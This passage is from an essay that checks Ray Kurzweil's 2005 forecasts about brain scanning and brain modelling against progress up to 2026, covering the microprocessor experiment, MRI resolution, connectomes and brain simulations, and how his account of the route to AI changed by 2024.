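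The complexity brake is also a generalisation about science, and such generalisations can fail. One reader of Kling's post replied that the world had looked hopelessly complex before Newton simplified it. AI Impacts considered the disagreement unresolved, because Allen and Greaves had no better measure of progress in neuroscience than Kurzweil had.

### Could a copy stand in for an explanation?

Some people thought the dispute was unnecessary. In *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, Cannon (2011) replied to Allen that scanning lets people simulate systems they do not understand. This is the argument for whole brain emulation, though Sandberg and Bostrom point out that the people copying the brain must still know which details matter.

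Kurzweil's plan was to reach an understanding of intelligence through engineering work on a copy of the brain. According to The New Atlantis, he told the audience at the 2009 Singularity Summit that nobody was claiming AI would come from simply emulating a brain. The reporter objected that Kurzweil and his followers had still not explained how the engineering work would lead to that understanding.

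The computer scientist Drew McDermott had raised much the same objection in *Kurzweil's argument for the success of AI* (2006), published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. Ben Goertzel responded in the same journal the following year. According to Proulx's (2007) summary of that response, one of McDermott's main criticisms was that people could scan a brain into a computer and still not understand human intelligence. McDermott also thought that Kurzweil had not proved his case and that machines could not keep improving themselves without limit.

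Goertzel was more sympathetic, though he found Kurzweil too confident and wanted uncertainty ranges on the predictions. He took Kurzweil's route to be scanning brains, building emulations of them, studying the emulations, and then designing AI. This partly answers McDermott, because a working emulation would be much easier to study than a living brain. Researchers could record everything in it, damage any part and run it again. It is unclear whether that access would be enough to explain how the emulation worked.

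### The microprocessor experiment

Neuroscientists can answer that question with a computer chip but not with a brain, because they have no complete account of a brain to check their conclusions against. Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, imagines a neuropsychologist who examines a hundred computers that have been hit with hammers. Those with no picture all have a damaged video card. She concludes that the video card is necessary for video, which is true but does not explain how a computer produces a picture.

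Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried something similar on a real design. They chose the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. A nearly identical version ran Atari's games console. A team called Visual6502 had already removed the chip's casing, photographed the silicon through a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 main transistors were connected. The team then wrote a simulator that could show the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, and it was accurate enough to run *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. Jonas and Kording treated the three games as if they were an animal's behaviours.

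Jonas and Kording knew what a good explanation of the chip would look like, because engineering students learn it. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out, perhaps by adding the numbers in two registers, and stores the result. The part that does arithmetic contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. They wanted to see whether the standard methods of neuroscience would lead towards this explanation.

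They first imitated brain damage by jamming each transistor in the "on" position and checking whether each game still produced its first image. They found that 1,565 transistors were not needed for any of the three games, 1,560 were needed for all three, and 186 were needed for only one. The chip's transistors carry out simple operations such as addition, which any number of programs can use. But a researcher who found the same pattern in a brain might well conclude, wrongly, that some cells were specific to *Donkey Kong*.

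The other methods had similar trouble:

| Method | What it found | What was really going on |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors into types by their connections | Several types | The chip has only one physical type |
| Comparing each transistor's activity with the screen | A few transistors whose activity closely tracked the brightness of the latest pixel | The ones they examined had no direct role in setting brightness |
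| Averaging activity across an area | Rhythms that looked like brain waves | The rhythms were by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether past activity in one area helps to predict activity in another | Some real influences between areas | It also missed a real influence during *Pitfall* |
| Reducing the activity of all the transistors to six patterns | Patterns that matched the chip's clock and its signal for reading and writing memory | The signals were real, but did not explain how the chip processes information |

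The last method did best, but Jonas and Kording could interpret its results because they had a list of 25 known signals to compare them with, which nobody has for the brain.

The results also looked a lot like results from real brains. For example, the chip's transistors were weakly correlated in pairs but strongly correlated across larger groups, as neurons are. Researchers who saw these patterns in a brain could easily take them as signs of progress.

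Kurzweil had drawn the opposite lesson from his own comparison with a computer, where he expected precise probes to yield "a detailed description of how the circuits actually work". Engineers can produce such a description because they already know about clocks, registers and adders, and can look for them. Jonas and Kording had more complete data than any engineer's probes could supply, but their methods did not use that knowledge. They write that if they had known the chip contained adders, they could have searched for them. The analysis lacked ideas about what to look for, which better sensors would not have provided.

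Jonas and Kording discuss many limits on how far the result carries over to brains. Neurons are noisy, have far more inputs than transistors and work in parallel on a huge scale. Most of these differences should make a brain harder to understand than a chip. Specialisation is an important exception. A processor uses the same adders for every program, whereas large mammalian brains have much more specialised parts, so damage to a brain region can be more informative than damage to a transistor.

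The experiment was also fairly crude. The simulated games started up, but nobody played them. Jonas and Kording did not run simple programs that repeat one operation, which might have revealed the adders. Neuroscientists who study hearing, by contrast, can choose the sounds they play, and this is partly why Watts had so much to build on. Jonas and Kording also tested familiar methods rather than the best that anyone could devise, and they concluded that neuroscientists could understand a microprocessor, but not with the methods then in use.

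The experiment is strong evidence against the idea that complete data leads to understanding more or less automatically, though it doesn't show that the brain is beyond understanding. Jonas and Kording thought that testing a proposed model of the brain would be fairly easy once somebody had found the right structure, but that the number of possible models was enormous. Kurzweil's plan to build models and test them was sensible, but it included no method for choosing among them, so there was no reason to expect the right model for every region by about 2025.

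The chip also gives Cannon's position some support. Its wiring diagram was enough to simulate it perfectly, even though the analysis did not explain it. The simulation worked because engineers know exactly how a transistor responds to its inputs. Neuroscientists do not know this for each neuron and synapse, and they cannot learn it from a wiring diagram alone.

In the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Will we ever understand the brain?* (2025), most of the twelve contributing neuroscientists suggested that we may never understand the brain completely. But Kurzweil needed only enough understanding to build something that worked.

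### A short recipe and a lot of experience

Jonas and Kording note that people also struggle to explain artificial neural networks. The designers of a network wrote its training procedure, but they often can't say how the trained network does its job. Jonas and Kording suggest that if the brain learns in a similar way, it may be hard to understand for the same reason. A scan of an adult brain would mostly show the results of learning, which could be far more complicated than the procedure that produced them.

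If the brain's initial design is short and experience supplies most of the rest, engineers could look for a procedure that learns well and give it plenty to learn from, without first explaining every region of a finished brain. Kurzweil came close to this view in his reply to Ray. He wrote that human-level AI would require "a learning, chaotic, self-organizing system" rather than billions of lines of hand-written rules, though he added that it would ultimately be biologically inspired.

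The learning procedure might not have to be the one the brain uses. In chapter 4, Kurzweil noted that backpropagation could not be how brains learn, because they do not appear to have the backward connections it needs, but that it could solve a wide range of pattern-recognition problems in computers. He already had an example of a useful learning method that did not come from a brain scan.

The genome argument can't show that such a method would be enough for human-level AI. At most, it shows that one fairly short recipe exists, the one evolution found. Tens of millions of bytes also leave room for much inborn structure, and a learning machine without it might need far more experience than a child, or might never catch up. In 2005, it was still reasonable to study the brain, the only example known to work. But if its design is as repetitive as Kurzweil believed, a thorough study of small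 samples might reveal its rules and reduce the need to send billions of nanobots through the whole brain.

The experience would also need a source, which is the fair point in Myers's joke about the missing game. In his 2007 response to McDermott, Goertzel proposed putting virtual talking parrots into Second Life, an online virtual world, where they would learn language by talking to thousands of people. He thought this kind of learning could succeed sooner than a full emulation of a human brain.

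## Did brain scanning and brain modelling advance as forecast?

People who debated whether better brain scans would lead to understanding assumed that the scans would arrive, but for the living human brain they mostly have not. Neuroscientists made a lot of progress between 2005 and 2026, with the biggest gains in animals, dead tissue and computer simulations.

The table scores Kurzweil's 2005 forecasts about neuroscience. Its last row leaves out language models, which did not come from brain scans.

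| Forecast in 2005 | Date | Position in 2025–26 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The resolution of non-invasive scanners doubles every year, by volume | From 2005 | Human functional scans reach about 0.35 mm; the trend implied 0.01 to 0.03 mm | Wrong |
| Nanobots scan the living brain from its capillaries | 2020s | Nobody has built one | Not met, and nothing close with three years left |
| A laboratory camera records up to 1,000 living neurons at once | No date | Microscopes record about a million in a mouse, but much more slowly than the camera's planned speed | Exceeded in number, not in speed |
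| Researchers understand in detail how every brain region works | About 2025 | Useful models of some circuits, mostly in animals | Missed |
| Researchers have the data and computers to simulate the whole brain | 2020s | Supercomputers run simulations with 86 billion neurons, but without a real wiring diagram | Nearly right about computers, wrong about data |
| Brain research yields effective software models of human intelligence | Mid-2020s | No such model | Missed |

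### How sharp are brain scanners now?

Kurzweil wrote that brain scanning was doubling each year in spatial resolution, temporal resolution and bandwidth. The claim about spatial resolution is easy to check for functional MRI, the most common method. He measured resolution by volume, so twenty yearly doublings work out as follows:

- Gain in volume: 2²⁰, or about a million
- Gain in length: the cube root of a million, or 100
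- Smallest visible detail in 2005: 1 to 3 mm
- Smallest visible detail in 2025: 0.01 to 0.03 mm, or 10 to 30 micrometres

Some of the sharpest functional scans so far come from the NexGen 7T, a scanner at the University of California, Berkeley. *Next-generation MRI scanner designed for ultra-high-resolution human brain imaging* (Feinberg, Beckett and colleagues, 2023) reports a resolution of 0.56 mm across the whole brain and 0.35 mm over a small part of it. The 0.35 mm figure is almost three times finer than the 1 mm of 2005, but Kurzweil's trend implied a hundredfold gain, so it is about 35 times coarser in each direction than forecast. Measured by volume, resolution improved about 23-fold in 18 years, doubling about every four years.

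Most researchers do not have a scanner like Berkeley's. Feinberg and colleagues put the resolution of a typical study at about 3 mm, the coarse end of the range for 2005. Silvia Bunge, a psychologist who was among the first to use the new Berkeley scanner, told Sanders that one of its voxels, or three-dimensional pixels, could cover about 850 neurons. A voxel on a standard hospital scanner covers about 600,000.

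The Berkeley team had to redesign much of the scanner to get this far. The signal in functional MRI fades within hundredths of a second, so a finer picture requires collecting more data in the same short time. The team built a coil that switches magnetic fields faster, which cut the delay before the signal could be read at 0.6 mm from 34 thousandths of a second to 17. They also surrounded the head with up to 96 small receivers, compared with 32 in a conventional scanner of this type. This kind of engineering gives no reason to expect a doubling every twelve months.

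Stronger magnets have not been an easy way to improve brain scans. The Berkeley magnet has a strength of 7 tesla. *Human fMRI at 11.7T* (Obriot, Amor and colleagues, 2026) describes the first functional scans of the whole human brain at 11.7 tesla, with a resolution of 1.2 mm. In early attempts on two volunteers, the researchers could not find the default mode network, a well-known set of regions that are active when a person rests. After they reduced the effects of machine vibrations and head movements, the network appeared in scans of four other volunteers. Each whole-brain image took about two seconds, no faster than functional MRI in 2005.

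*Advancing whole‐brain BOLD functional MRI in humans at 10.5 T* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports scans of the whole brain at a resolution of 1.58 mm, using a field of 10.5 tesla. *Functional MRI of the Human Hippocampus at 10.5T* (2026) reports a resolution of 0.5 mm in the hippocampus, deep in the brain, where the previous best was 0.8 mm.

The field's own targets also fall far short of Kurzweil's trend. Vizioli, Dowdle and colleagues report that the BRAIN Initiative, an American research programme, challenged scanner researchers to reach voxels of 0.1 microlitres and then 0.01. The smaller voxel is a cube about 0.2 mm across, roughly twenty times the 10 micrometres that the trend gives for 2025. Because functional MRI tracks blood oxygen, smaller voxels would at some point mostly show blood vessels in more detail.

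Still, the improvement from 1 mm to 0.35 mm has helped researchers learn how the brain works. The cortex has six layers. In the sensory areas, according to *Bridging the gap with invasive imaging*, signals from the senses mostly arrive in the middle layers, while feedback from other areas arrives in the inner and outer ones. In the primary visual cortex, which is only about 2 mm thick, Feinberg and colleagues could separate activity at two depths that ordinary scans at 0.8 mm blur together. Researchers can use the depth of activity to work out which way information is flowing, as well as which region is active.

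### Did anyone scan the brain from inside?

Kurzweil relied on nanobots more than on scanners outside the skull. In a talk, Kurzweil (2006) described robotic blood cells as "circa 2020 scenarios". Researchers were testing devices in animals at the time, but he said he "would not call them nanobots quite yet". By December 2026, nobody had sent a robot through a capillary to scan a brain.

In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) judge that no current or easily foreseeable technology will record every neuron in a mouse's brain at useful speeds. The one possible exception they mention is "neural dust", tiny implanted sensors, which they call speculative. They expect recordings of every neuron in a human brain to stay permanently out of reach. "Permanently" may be too strong, since it rules out inventions that nobody has thought of yet, but the forecast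 for the 2020s required such recordings to be nearly possible by now.

For now, recording single neurons in a living person requires putting electrodes into the brain. One team recorded 596 neurons during brain operations on eight patients, using thin silicon probes called Neuropixels. A single probe could record up to about 100 neurons at once, usually for 10 to 20 minutes. That is about one in 860 million of the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons. Neuralink's implant, which lets people with paralysis control a computer, has 1,024 electrodes.

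Even these tiny samples show that some neurons in the prefrontal cortex respond to particular word meanings, and that their activity also depends on the rest of the sentence. Other recordings from the same area show the structure of a word before the person says it. These results are clues to how the brain handles language, but they don't explain it. As with Jonas and Kording's transistors, a neuron that tracks a word's meaning may not produce that meaning.

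In animals, the forecasts underestimated how many neurons could be recorded at once. In 2005, Kurzweil described a camera at the University of Pennsylvania that could record about 100 neurons at once, and a planned version that would record 1,000. The planned version would be fast enough to catch each neuron firing, but surgeons would have to expose the surface of the brain. A year later he wrongly told his audience that the latest scanners could show individual connections without surgery. Zanichelli and colleagues report that microscopes can now follow about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex. These microscopes track calcium, which rises when a neuron fires, but take at most about ten pictures a second, so they miss many individual pulses. A faster method follows 25,000 to 33,000 neurons in a young zebrafish at over 200 pictures a second, but the results so far come from a single fish.

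Zanichelli and colleagues also estimate how much data such recordings capture each second, based on the number of neurons and the recording speed. The figure has risen about a hundredfold since 2008, doubling roughly every two and a half years. At Kurzweil's rate it would have risen about 130,000-fold. The hundredfold gain still changed what researchers can study in small animals, but nobody has yet recorded more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once while catching each pulse.

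### How much of a brain can researchers map?

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system, or part of one, and the connections between them. Researchers make one by slicing and imaging a dead brain, as they would for uploading. They usually image it with an electron microscope. Software then traces the neurons, and people check for mistakes, such as a nerve fibre joined to the wrong cell.

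| Connectome | Published | Neurons | Extent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 1986 | 302 | Whole nervous system |
| Adult female fruit fly | 2024 | About 130,000–140,000 | Whole brain |
| Human temporal cortex | 2024 | About 16,000 | 1 mm³, or 0.00007% of the brain |
| Mouse visual cortex | 2025 | About 120,000 | 1 mm³, or 0.2% of the brain |
| Adult male fruit fly | 2025 | About 166,000 | Brain and nerve cord |

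The maps of the two cubic millimetres of cortex are far from finished. When the team behind the human map released it, people had checked only 104 of its neurons. The mouse map has about 523 million synapses, and by January 2025 people had corrected the tracing of about 1,700 of its axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's output. Several teams have photographed the whole brain of a young zebrafish, which has about 100,000 neurons, and in 2025 they were still checking the tracing.

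The worm and the female fruit fly give a rough growth rate:

- From 302 neurons in 1986 to about 140,000 in 2024 is a 460-fold increase, or 8.9 doublings in 38 years. That is one doubling every 4.3 years.
- From 140,000 neurons to 86 billion is a further 600,000-fold increase, or 19.2 doublings. At the same rate, they would take about 83 years, until 2107 or so.

Two data points are a weak basis for a forecast, and the growth between them was uneven. Most of it came in the last few years, when neural-network software took over much of the tracing. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that mapping a neuron cost about $16,500 for the worm and costs about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. At $100 a neuron, a human connectome would cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of their report, projects about $1 a neuron by 2030, which would cut the total to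 about $86 billion.

Besides money, equipment and labor are obstacles to mapping a whole human brain. Photographing one within ten years would take about 30,000 electron microscopes. Reviewers of the human fragment spent more than three and a half hours on each neuron, and at that pace reviewing 86 billion neurons would take about 150 million years of full-time work. Better software has already reduced the work per neuron, but it would have to eliminate nearly all of that work to make mapping a whole brain practical.

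The growth of connectomes doesn't test Kurzweil's trend, which concerned how finely scanners would resolve a living brain. Connectome figures count neurons in dead tissue, and electron microscopes already had the necessary resolution in 1986, when they could show the worm's synapses. The later gains were in the speed and cost of covering more tissue. The 4.3-year doubling time for connectomes therefore doesn't refute his yearly doubling, and a shorter one wouldn't have confirmed it.

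Coarser maps have also become faster to make. The Texas scanner that Kurzweil mentioned in 2005 needed a month to image a mouse brain. By 2024, another team could image one in about 24 hours for each colour of dye, at a slightly coarser resolution. The team made the tissue swell to three times its width so that an ordinary light microscope could resolve finer detail. The pictures are too coarse to trace every connection, but they can show where selected neurons send their fibres.

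Kurzweil's 2005 argument required mapping only enough of each brain region to show its basic pattern, not the whole brain. A cubic millimetre of cortex might be enough for that. But samples of this size and detail became available only in the 2020s, for two areas of cortex in two species. By his timetable, researchers should have been finishing their models of every region by about 2025, when they had only recently received the first good data for one or two.

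### Did working models follow the maps?

The worm is the longest-running test of whether a map leads quickly to a model, because researchers have had its connectome since 1986. In 2011 David Dalrymple, who was trying to simulate the worm at MIT, wrote that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem was still open in 2020. He gave up his project in 2012, and Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* (2025) reports that the problem was still open in 2025. OpenWorm, a separate effort, still existed but had made little progress towards a scientific simulation of the whole brain, for lack of data.

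The missing data mostly concern what the connections do. A standard connectome shows which neurons connect, but little about which chemicals they release, how strongly one affects another, or how hormones and similar substances change their behaviour. Modellers have to guess these things or measure them in living animals. They have had some success with the worm: Zanichelli and colleagues describe simulations that include a body and reproduce basic behaviours. But although the worm has only 302 neurons, nobody had a convincing model of the whole animal almost forty years after they were mapped.

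The fruit fly fits Kurzweil's forecast better. Its connectome soon led to whole-brain models that correctly predicted how neurons respond and what some circuits do in feeding and grooming. In the brainstem of a young zebrafish, researchers traced about 3,000 neurons and 75,000 synapses, including a circuit that turns signals about the speed of an eye movement into signals that hold the eye in place. A very simple model built from this wiring also correctly predicted how strongly each group of neurons responds to eye position, as measured earlier in 20 other fish.

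Results like this one are about principles, because they connect a pattern of wiring to its function. But the researchers already knew what the eye circuit was for and had recordings to check the model against, and Watts had similar advantages with hearing. The successes therefore support Kurzweil's claim that good data can lead quickly to a model, though mainly for circuits that scientists already partly understood.

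Researchers can also model neurons without finding the principles by which they work. In 2025 a team trained a neural network on 900 minutes of recordings from about 67,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice that were watching videos. The network could then predict how the neurons would respond to new videos. Such a model helps researchers plan experiments, since testing thousands of images on a computer is much easier than showing them to a mouse. But researchers then have to explain how the model works as well as how the visual cortex does.

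The forecast that every region of the human brain would be understood in detail by about 2025 clearly failed. Kurzweil's count of a couple of dozen modelled regions would be hard to repeat, because he never defined how good a model had to be, but some basic facts are still unknown. Zanichelli and colleagues note that scientists have a "surprisingly poor understanding" of how many synapses a neuron has in different areas of the human brain. Scientists also don't know what share of a neuron's connections are local.

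### What did Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project achieve?

The two best-known attempts to simulate a brain began without complete brain maps. The Blue Brain Project started in Switzerland in 2005, the year of Kurzweil's book, and aimed to simulate a rodent's brain digitally. Its director, Henry Markram, said in a 2009 TED talk that it was possible to build a human brain within ten years. According to an essay on the website of the State of Brain Emulation Report 2025, the European Union's Human Brain Project later took up related goals. That project started in 2013 with a planned budget of roughly €1 billion over a decade.

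Blue Brain's largest recent model covers 36 cubic millimetres of the part of the rat cortex that deals with touch. It has 4.2 million neurons, about 6 percent of the number in a mouse's whole brain, and 14.2 billion synapses. Since no connectome was available, the team had to infer the wiring. They filled a virtual block of cortex with copies of real neurons of 60 types, in the proportions that experiments had found. Software then connected neurons wherever their branches came close together, and removed connections until the number matched measurements from real tissue. The team also adjusted each type of neuron until it behaved like its counterpart in laboratory recordings.

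The finished model's spontaneous activity and its response to a simulated movement of the whiskers resembled those of a living animal. When the team switched off selected neurons, the effects resembled those in animal experiments. But the whisker test was an odd choice, because the model represents a part of the touch cortex that doesn't specialise in whiskers.

The more serious criticism concerns the inferred wiring. The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that the method aims for a brain that is realistic only "in the statistical sense". Real neurons may follow rules about which partners to connect with, and a model that connects them by closeness can miss those rules. A model that matches an animal's activity may still have the wrong wiring, because many different combinations of settings can produce much the same activity. This is a large gap for anyone seeking the brain's principles,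 because the rules of connection are part of what they want to discover.

A smaller model from the Allen Institute, a research centre in Seattle, revealed more about wiring. It represents a column of mouse visual cortex with about 52,000 detailed neurons, surrounded by 179,000 simpler ones. In 2020 the team compared the model's responses with recordings from real mice, then changed its circuits and repeated the comparison. They used the differences to predict how certain connections in the visual cortex should be organised, and independent experiments confirmed some of the predictions. In a later study, researchers found that the model got some electrical signals wrong, and improved it by adjusting the strength of its connections and adding feedback from other brain areas.

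Blue Brain's methods for combining scattered data influenced later models of the mouse, and other researchers can download its simulation software and part of the model. The essay from the State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 says the project advanced tools and data, but that several of its original goals proved harder than expected. The Human Brain Project ended in 2023. Neither project simulated a whole rodent brain at this level of detail, let alone a human one.

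### Can anyone simulate a whole human brain?

Researchers can now run simulations with as many neurons as a human brain. In 2005, Kurzweil's example was a simulated piece of cerebellum with 10,000 neurons. In 2021, a Japanese team published one with 68 billion, close to the number in a human cerebellum. It ran on the K supercomputer, 578 times slower than real time. The team tested it on a reflex that moves the eyes to follow a moving scene, and the main output neurons fired at rates within the range measured in animals.

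A later project, the Digital Twin Brain, simulated 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 graphics processors. It ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time, depending on how often the neurons fired. It had 47.8 trillion synapses, compared with estimates of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion for a real brain. Its wiring came from scans with voxels 3 mm across, which show roughly how strongly one area connects with another but not which neurons are involved. Zanichelli and colleagues describe such simulations as mainly a test of whether computers can handle networks of this size.

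The team adjusted the model until its activity resembled functional MRI scans of people judging pictures. Over the whole cortex, the correlation between the simulated and real signals was 0.75, where 1 would be a perfect match. But the team had tuned the model to match such signals, and each signal averages over a huge number of neurons, so many different networks could probably have fitted it. The simulation is the size of a human brain but doesn't reproduce its circuits, so there is no reason to expect it to think.

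Kurzweil was therefore more accurate about computers than about scanning. His forecast needed both, and the State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 identifies the lack of good experimental data as the main barrier to better models, ahead of hardware and algorithms. Where hardware limits simulations of mammal brains, the constraints are mostly memory and the speed of moving data between chips. Kurzweil's main measure, calculations per second, captures neither.

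The shortage of data may partly reflect a shortage of people. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 including related fields. Those who still believe in the brain route could reasonably argue that work on connectomes was never properly funded, since more microscopes would produce more maps. That argument is much weaker for functional MRI, which has long been the main tool for studying the human brain and still improved at about a quarter of the predicted rate. It also doesn't apply to nanobots, because nobody has shown how to build one that could do the job.

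## How did Kurzweil's account of the route change by 2024?

Kurzweil predicted in 2005 that neuroscientists would understand every region of the brain by 2025, but he revised his route to human-level AI before then. By 2012 his plan needed far less brain scanning, and in 2024 he explained the progress of AI without relying on it. He kept 2029 as his date for human-level AI throughout.

### From several hundred regions to one procedure

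The first sign of a change came in 2010. According to a report of his talk at that year's Singularity Summit, Kurzweil said that reverse-engineering the brain was not strictly necessary. This is limited evidence that he had changed his mind, because the remark is second-hand and would also fit the weak reading of his 2005 forecast, in which the brain was only the best of several sources of ideas.

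The change is much clearer in his 2012 book, *How to Create a Mind*. In 2005 he had expected researchers to model several hundred brain regions, each with its own function. In the book he argued that the neocortex, about 80 percent of a human brain, runs the same procedure everywhere. He told O'Keefe that its basic unit is a module of roughly 100 neurons that learns to recognise a pattern. About 300 million of these modules form a hierarchy, in which higher levels recognise patterns among the patterns below. When someone reads, some modules might respond to the strokes of a letter, others to the whole letter, and others to a word or an idea.

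Kurzweil acknowledged that this went against much of neuroscience, which looks for different procedures in different regions. Hawkins had made a similar argument in 2004. If they were right, researchers had only one procedure to work out for most of the brain, and a good theory of a single module might be enough to start building, without nanobots in every capillary.

This plan still started with understanding the brain. In *About The Author*, a self-interview on the book's website, Kurzweil wrote that if people could understand the brain's algorithms, they could recreate its techniques on a powerful enough computer. But he had changed his mind about how much data he needed. In 2005 he wanted thousands of trillions of bytes from scans and neural models, whereas by 2012 he had a theory and was ready to describe the machine.

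### A digital neocortex that reads the Web

In *How to Make a Mind*, an article drawn from the book, Kurzweil (2013) explained how he would educate a digital neocortex. He would start with networks that had already learned to recognise speech, printed characters and the structures of language. The system would then read documents repeatedly, mastering about one conceptual level with each reading. The Web offered billions of pages to learn from. He concentrated on language partly because its hierarchy resembles the hierarchy of thought, and partly because a machine that could read might eventually master everything people had put online. In late 2012 he joined Google, where he led a team working on machine intelligence and language understanding.

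This plan has much in common with a language model, including a general learning procedure, many levels and a huge supply of human writing. But Kurzweil did not expect these to be enough, so he wanted to add one module to keep checking the system's ideas for contradictions and another to search unrelated fields for solutions to open problems. He also wanted to include hand-checked facts and formulas like those in Wolfram|Alpha, a program that computes answers to factual questions. Its creator, Stephen Wolfram, had told him that self-learning systems typically reached about 80 percent accuracy, compared with about 90 percent for Alpha.

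Language models also learn differently from the machine Kurzweil designed. Backpropagation adjusts all their layers together, so nobody has to teach them one conceptual level at a time. Kurzweil was right about where such a machine would get its experience, but his design was more complicated than the one that succeeded.

### Layers, data and cheap computing

In his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil tells the history of AI as a contest between two approaches. In one, the symbolic approach, programmers write down the rules an expert would follow. Kurzweil argues that this runs into a "complexity ceiling", because any combination of rules might interact badly. A set of n rules has 2ⁿ − 1 possible combinations, so 10 rules have 1,023 and 100 rules have more than 10³⁰. Even if very few combinations cause trouble, adding a rule eventually creates more mistakes than it fixes.

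The connectionist approach uses neural networks, which learn from examples. When Kurzweil visited the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt in 1964, Rosenblatt showed him the Perceptron, a network with a single layer. It could recognise printed letters even when Kurzweil covered parts of them, but it did much worse when he changed their size or font.

A single layer can't learn some very simple tasks either. One is "exclusive or", in which a unit should fire if exactly one of its two inputs is on. Suppose the unit multiplies the inputs by connection strengths w₁ and w₂, adds the results, and fires if the total is above a threshold t:

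- With both inputs off, the total is 0 and the unit must stay silent, so t cannot be below 0.
- With only one input on, the unit must fire, so w₁ and w₂ must both be greater than t.
- With both inputs on, the total is w₁ + w₂, which must then also be greater than t. The unit fires when it should stay silent.

Adding another layer solves the problem. One unit detects that at least one input is on, another detects that both are, and a unit in the next layer fires if it receives a signal from the first but not the second.

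In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book on the limits of single-layer networks, and neural-network research lost most of its funding. Kurzweil recalls Rosenblatt telling him in 1964 that stacking layers would help, though Rosenblatt had not yet tried it. Rosenblatt died in 1971. Networks with many layers turned out to need more computing power and training data than was practical until the mid-2010s. Kurzweil calculates that the price-performance of computing rose by a factor of about 2.8 billion between 1969 and 2016. Networks with a hundred layers became feasible, and he credits them with the most spectacular recent advances.

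The training data did not even have to be very accurate. Bostrom doubted in 1998 that the real world could provide the detailed error signal that backpropagation needs. Kurzweil reports experiments in which only 60 percent of the training examples had the right label, and the networks still reached well over 90 percent accuracy. If the wrong labels are random and there are enough examples, the errors tend to cancel out.

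Brain scans play no part in this history. Kurzweil writes that the brain inspired the first neural networks only abstractly, because people devised them before anyone knew in detail how biological networks are organised. He also recounts that in October 2014 Tomaso Poggio, the MIT vision researcher, said that describing the content of an image would be one of the hardest things for a machine to do and would require another cycle of basic research. Poggio thought it was at least twenty years away. Google presented software that could do it the following month. Kurzweil tells the story to show that people belittle AI's achievements once it has made them, but it also shows that engineers reached a goal without the research that a vision expert thought they needed.

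The brain does appear later in the chapter, after what Kurzweil calls "a small detour" into the history of evolution. In 2005 a simulated cerebellum was some of his best evidence that brain data could lead to software. In 2024 he uses the cerebellum to explain how people catch a ball. A fielder moves so that the hand and the ball keep the same relative positions as in earlier catches, rather than solving equations for the ball's path. Kurzweil also writes that deep learning, the training of many-layered networks, is "re-creating the powers of the neocortex". He no longer uses neuroscience as the expected source of a design for intelligent machines, as he did in 2005, but to explain why a design engineers already have works so well.

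| | 2005 book | 2024 book |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the software | Principles found by reverse-engineering the brain, combined with existing AI methods | Many-layered neural networks trained on data |
| Role of brain scanning | Provides the data for models of every region | None in the history of AI's progress |
| Role of nanobots | Scan the brain from inside in the 2020s | Help connect brains to computers in the 2030s |
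| Explanation of progress | Exponential growth in computing, scanning and brain models | Exponential growth in computing, which made large networks and large amounts of data usable |
| Date of human-level AI | 2029 | 2029 |

Kurzweil also reversed the order of events. In 2005 he expected machines in the brain to help people build human-level AI, but by 2024 he expected superhuman AI to help people build those machines. He now expects the machines later, too. The 2005 book mentions people running software in their brains in the 2020s, but by 2013 he was telling O'Keefe that brains would connect to computers in the 2030s, and the 2024 book gives the same decade. He could keep 2029 as his date for human-level AI because, in his new account, it no longer depended on putting tiny devices in the brain.

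By 2024, brain emulation had become a separate project from building human-level AI. The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of* quotes a passage from the 2024 book in which Kurzweil expects researchers to spend the next two decades working out "what level of brain emulation is sufficient". In 2005 he had expected a functional simulation that passed the Turing test to answer that question. A language model that passes the test can't answer it, because it does not simulate a brain. Engineers could therefore meet the 2029 date without getting much closer to uploading.

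### Was it the same plan all along?

Kurzweil does not present any of this as a change. In the introduction to the 2024 book, he says the 2005 book was about cheaper computing, a better understanding of biology and engineering at smaller scales. He concludes that "we have kept on schedule for the Singularity", the merger of people with AI that he expects around 2045. He does not mention, there or in his history of AI, that he had expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain.

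Kurzweil has a reasonable defence, though. In 2005 he wrote that brain data would improve "self-organizing" methods, which adjust themselves as they learn, and his examples included neural networks and his own company's speech recogniser. In 2012 he could point to MobilEye, a collision-warning system already in some Volvos and BMWs, which drew partly on Poggio's model of vision in the brain. On this view, the plan was always to build learning machines inspired by the brain, and engineers needed less inspiration from it than he had expected.

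Some reviewers describe the history in ways that support Kurzweil. A Cato Institute review presents connectionism as based on the structure of the neocortex. The New Republic traces ChatGPT to connectionist designs from the 1950s and 1960s.

If engineers had the blueprints by the 1960s, they did not need brain scans from the 2020s. The Cato reviewer's description is also hard to reconcile with Kurzweil's statement that people devised neural networks before they knew how the brain's networks were organised. In 2005 Kurzweil said the main obstacle was a lack of knowledge about the brain, which the scanners of the day were too crude to provide. That explanation turned out to be wrong, and in 2024 he instead said the obstacle had been a lack of computing power and data.

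The Rosenblatt story makes the change more striking. If Kurzweil had believed since 1964 that enough layers and training data could handle almost any complexity, he could have forecast the right route in 2005 by extending his graph of computing prices, but he wrote a long chapter on the brain instead. Rosenblatt's remark probably seems more important now that it has proved right.

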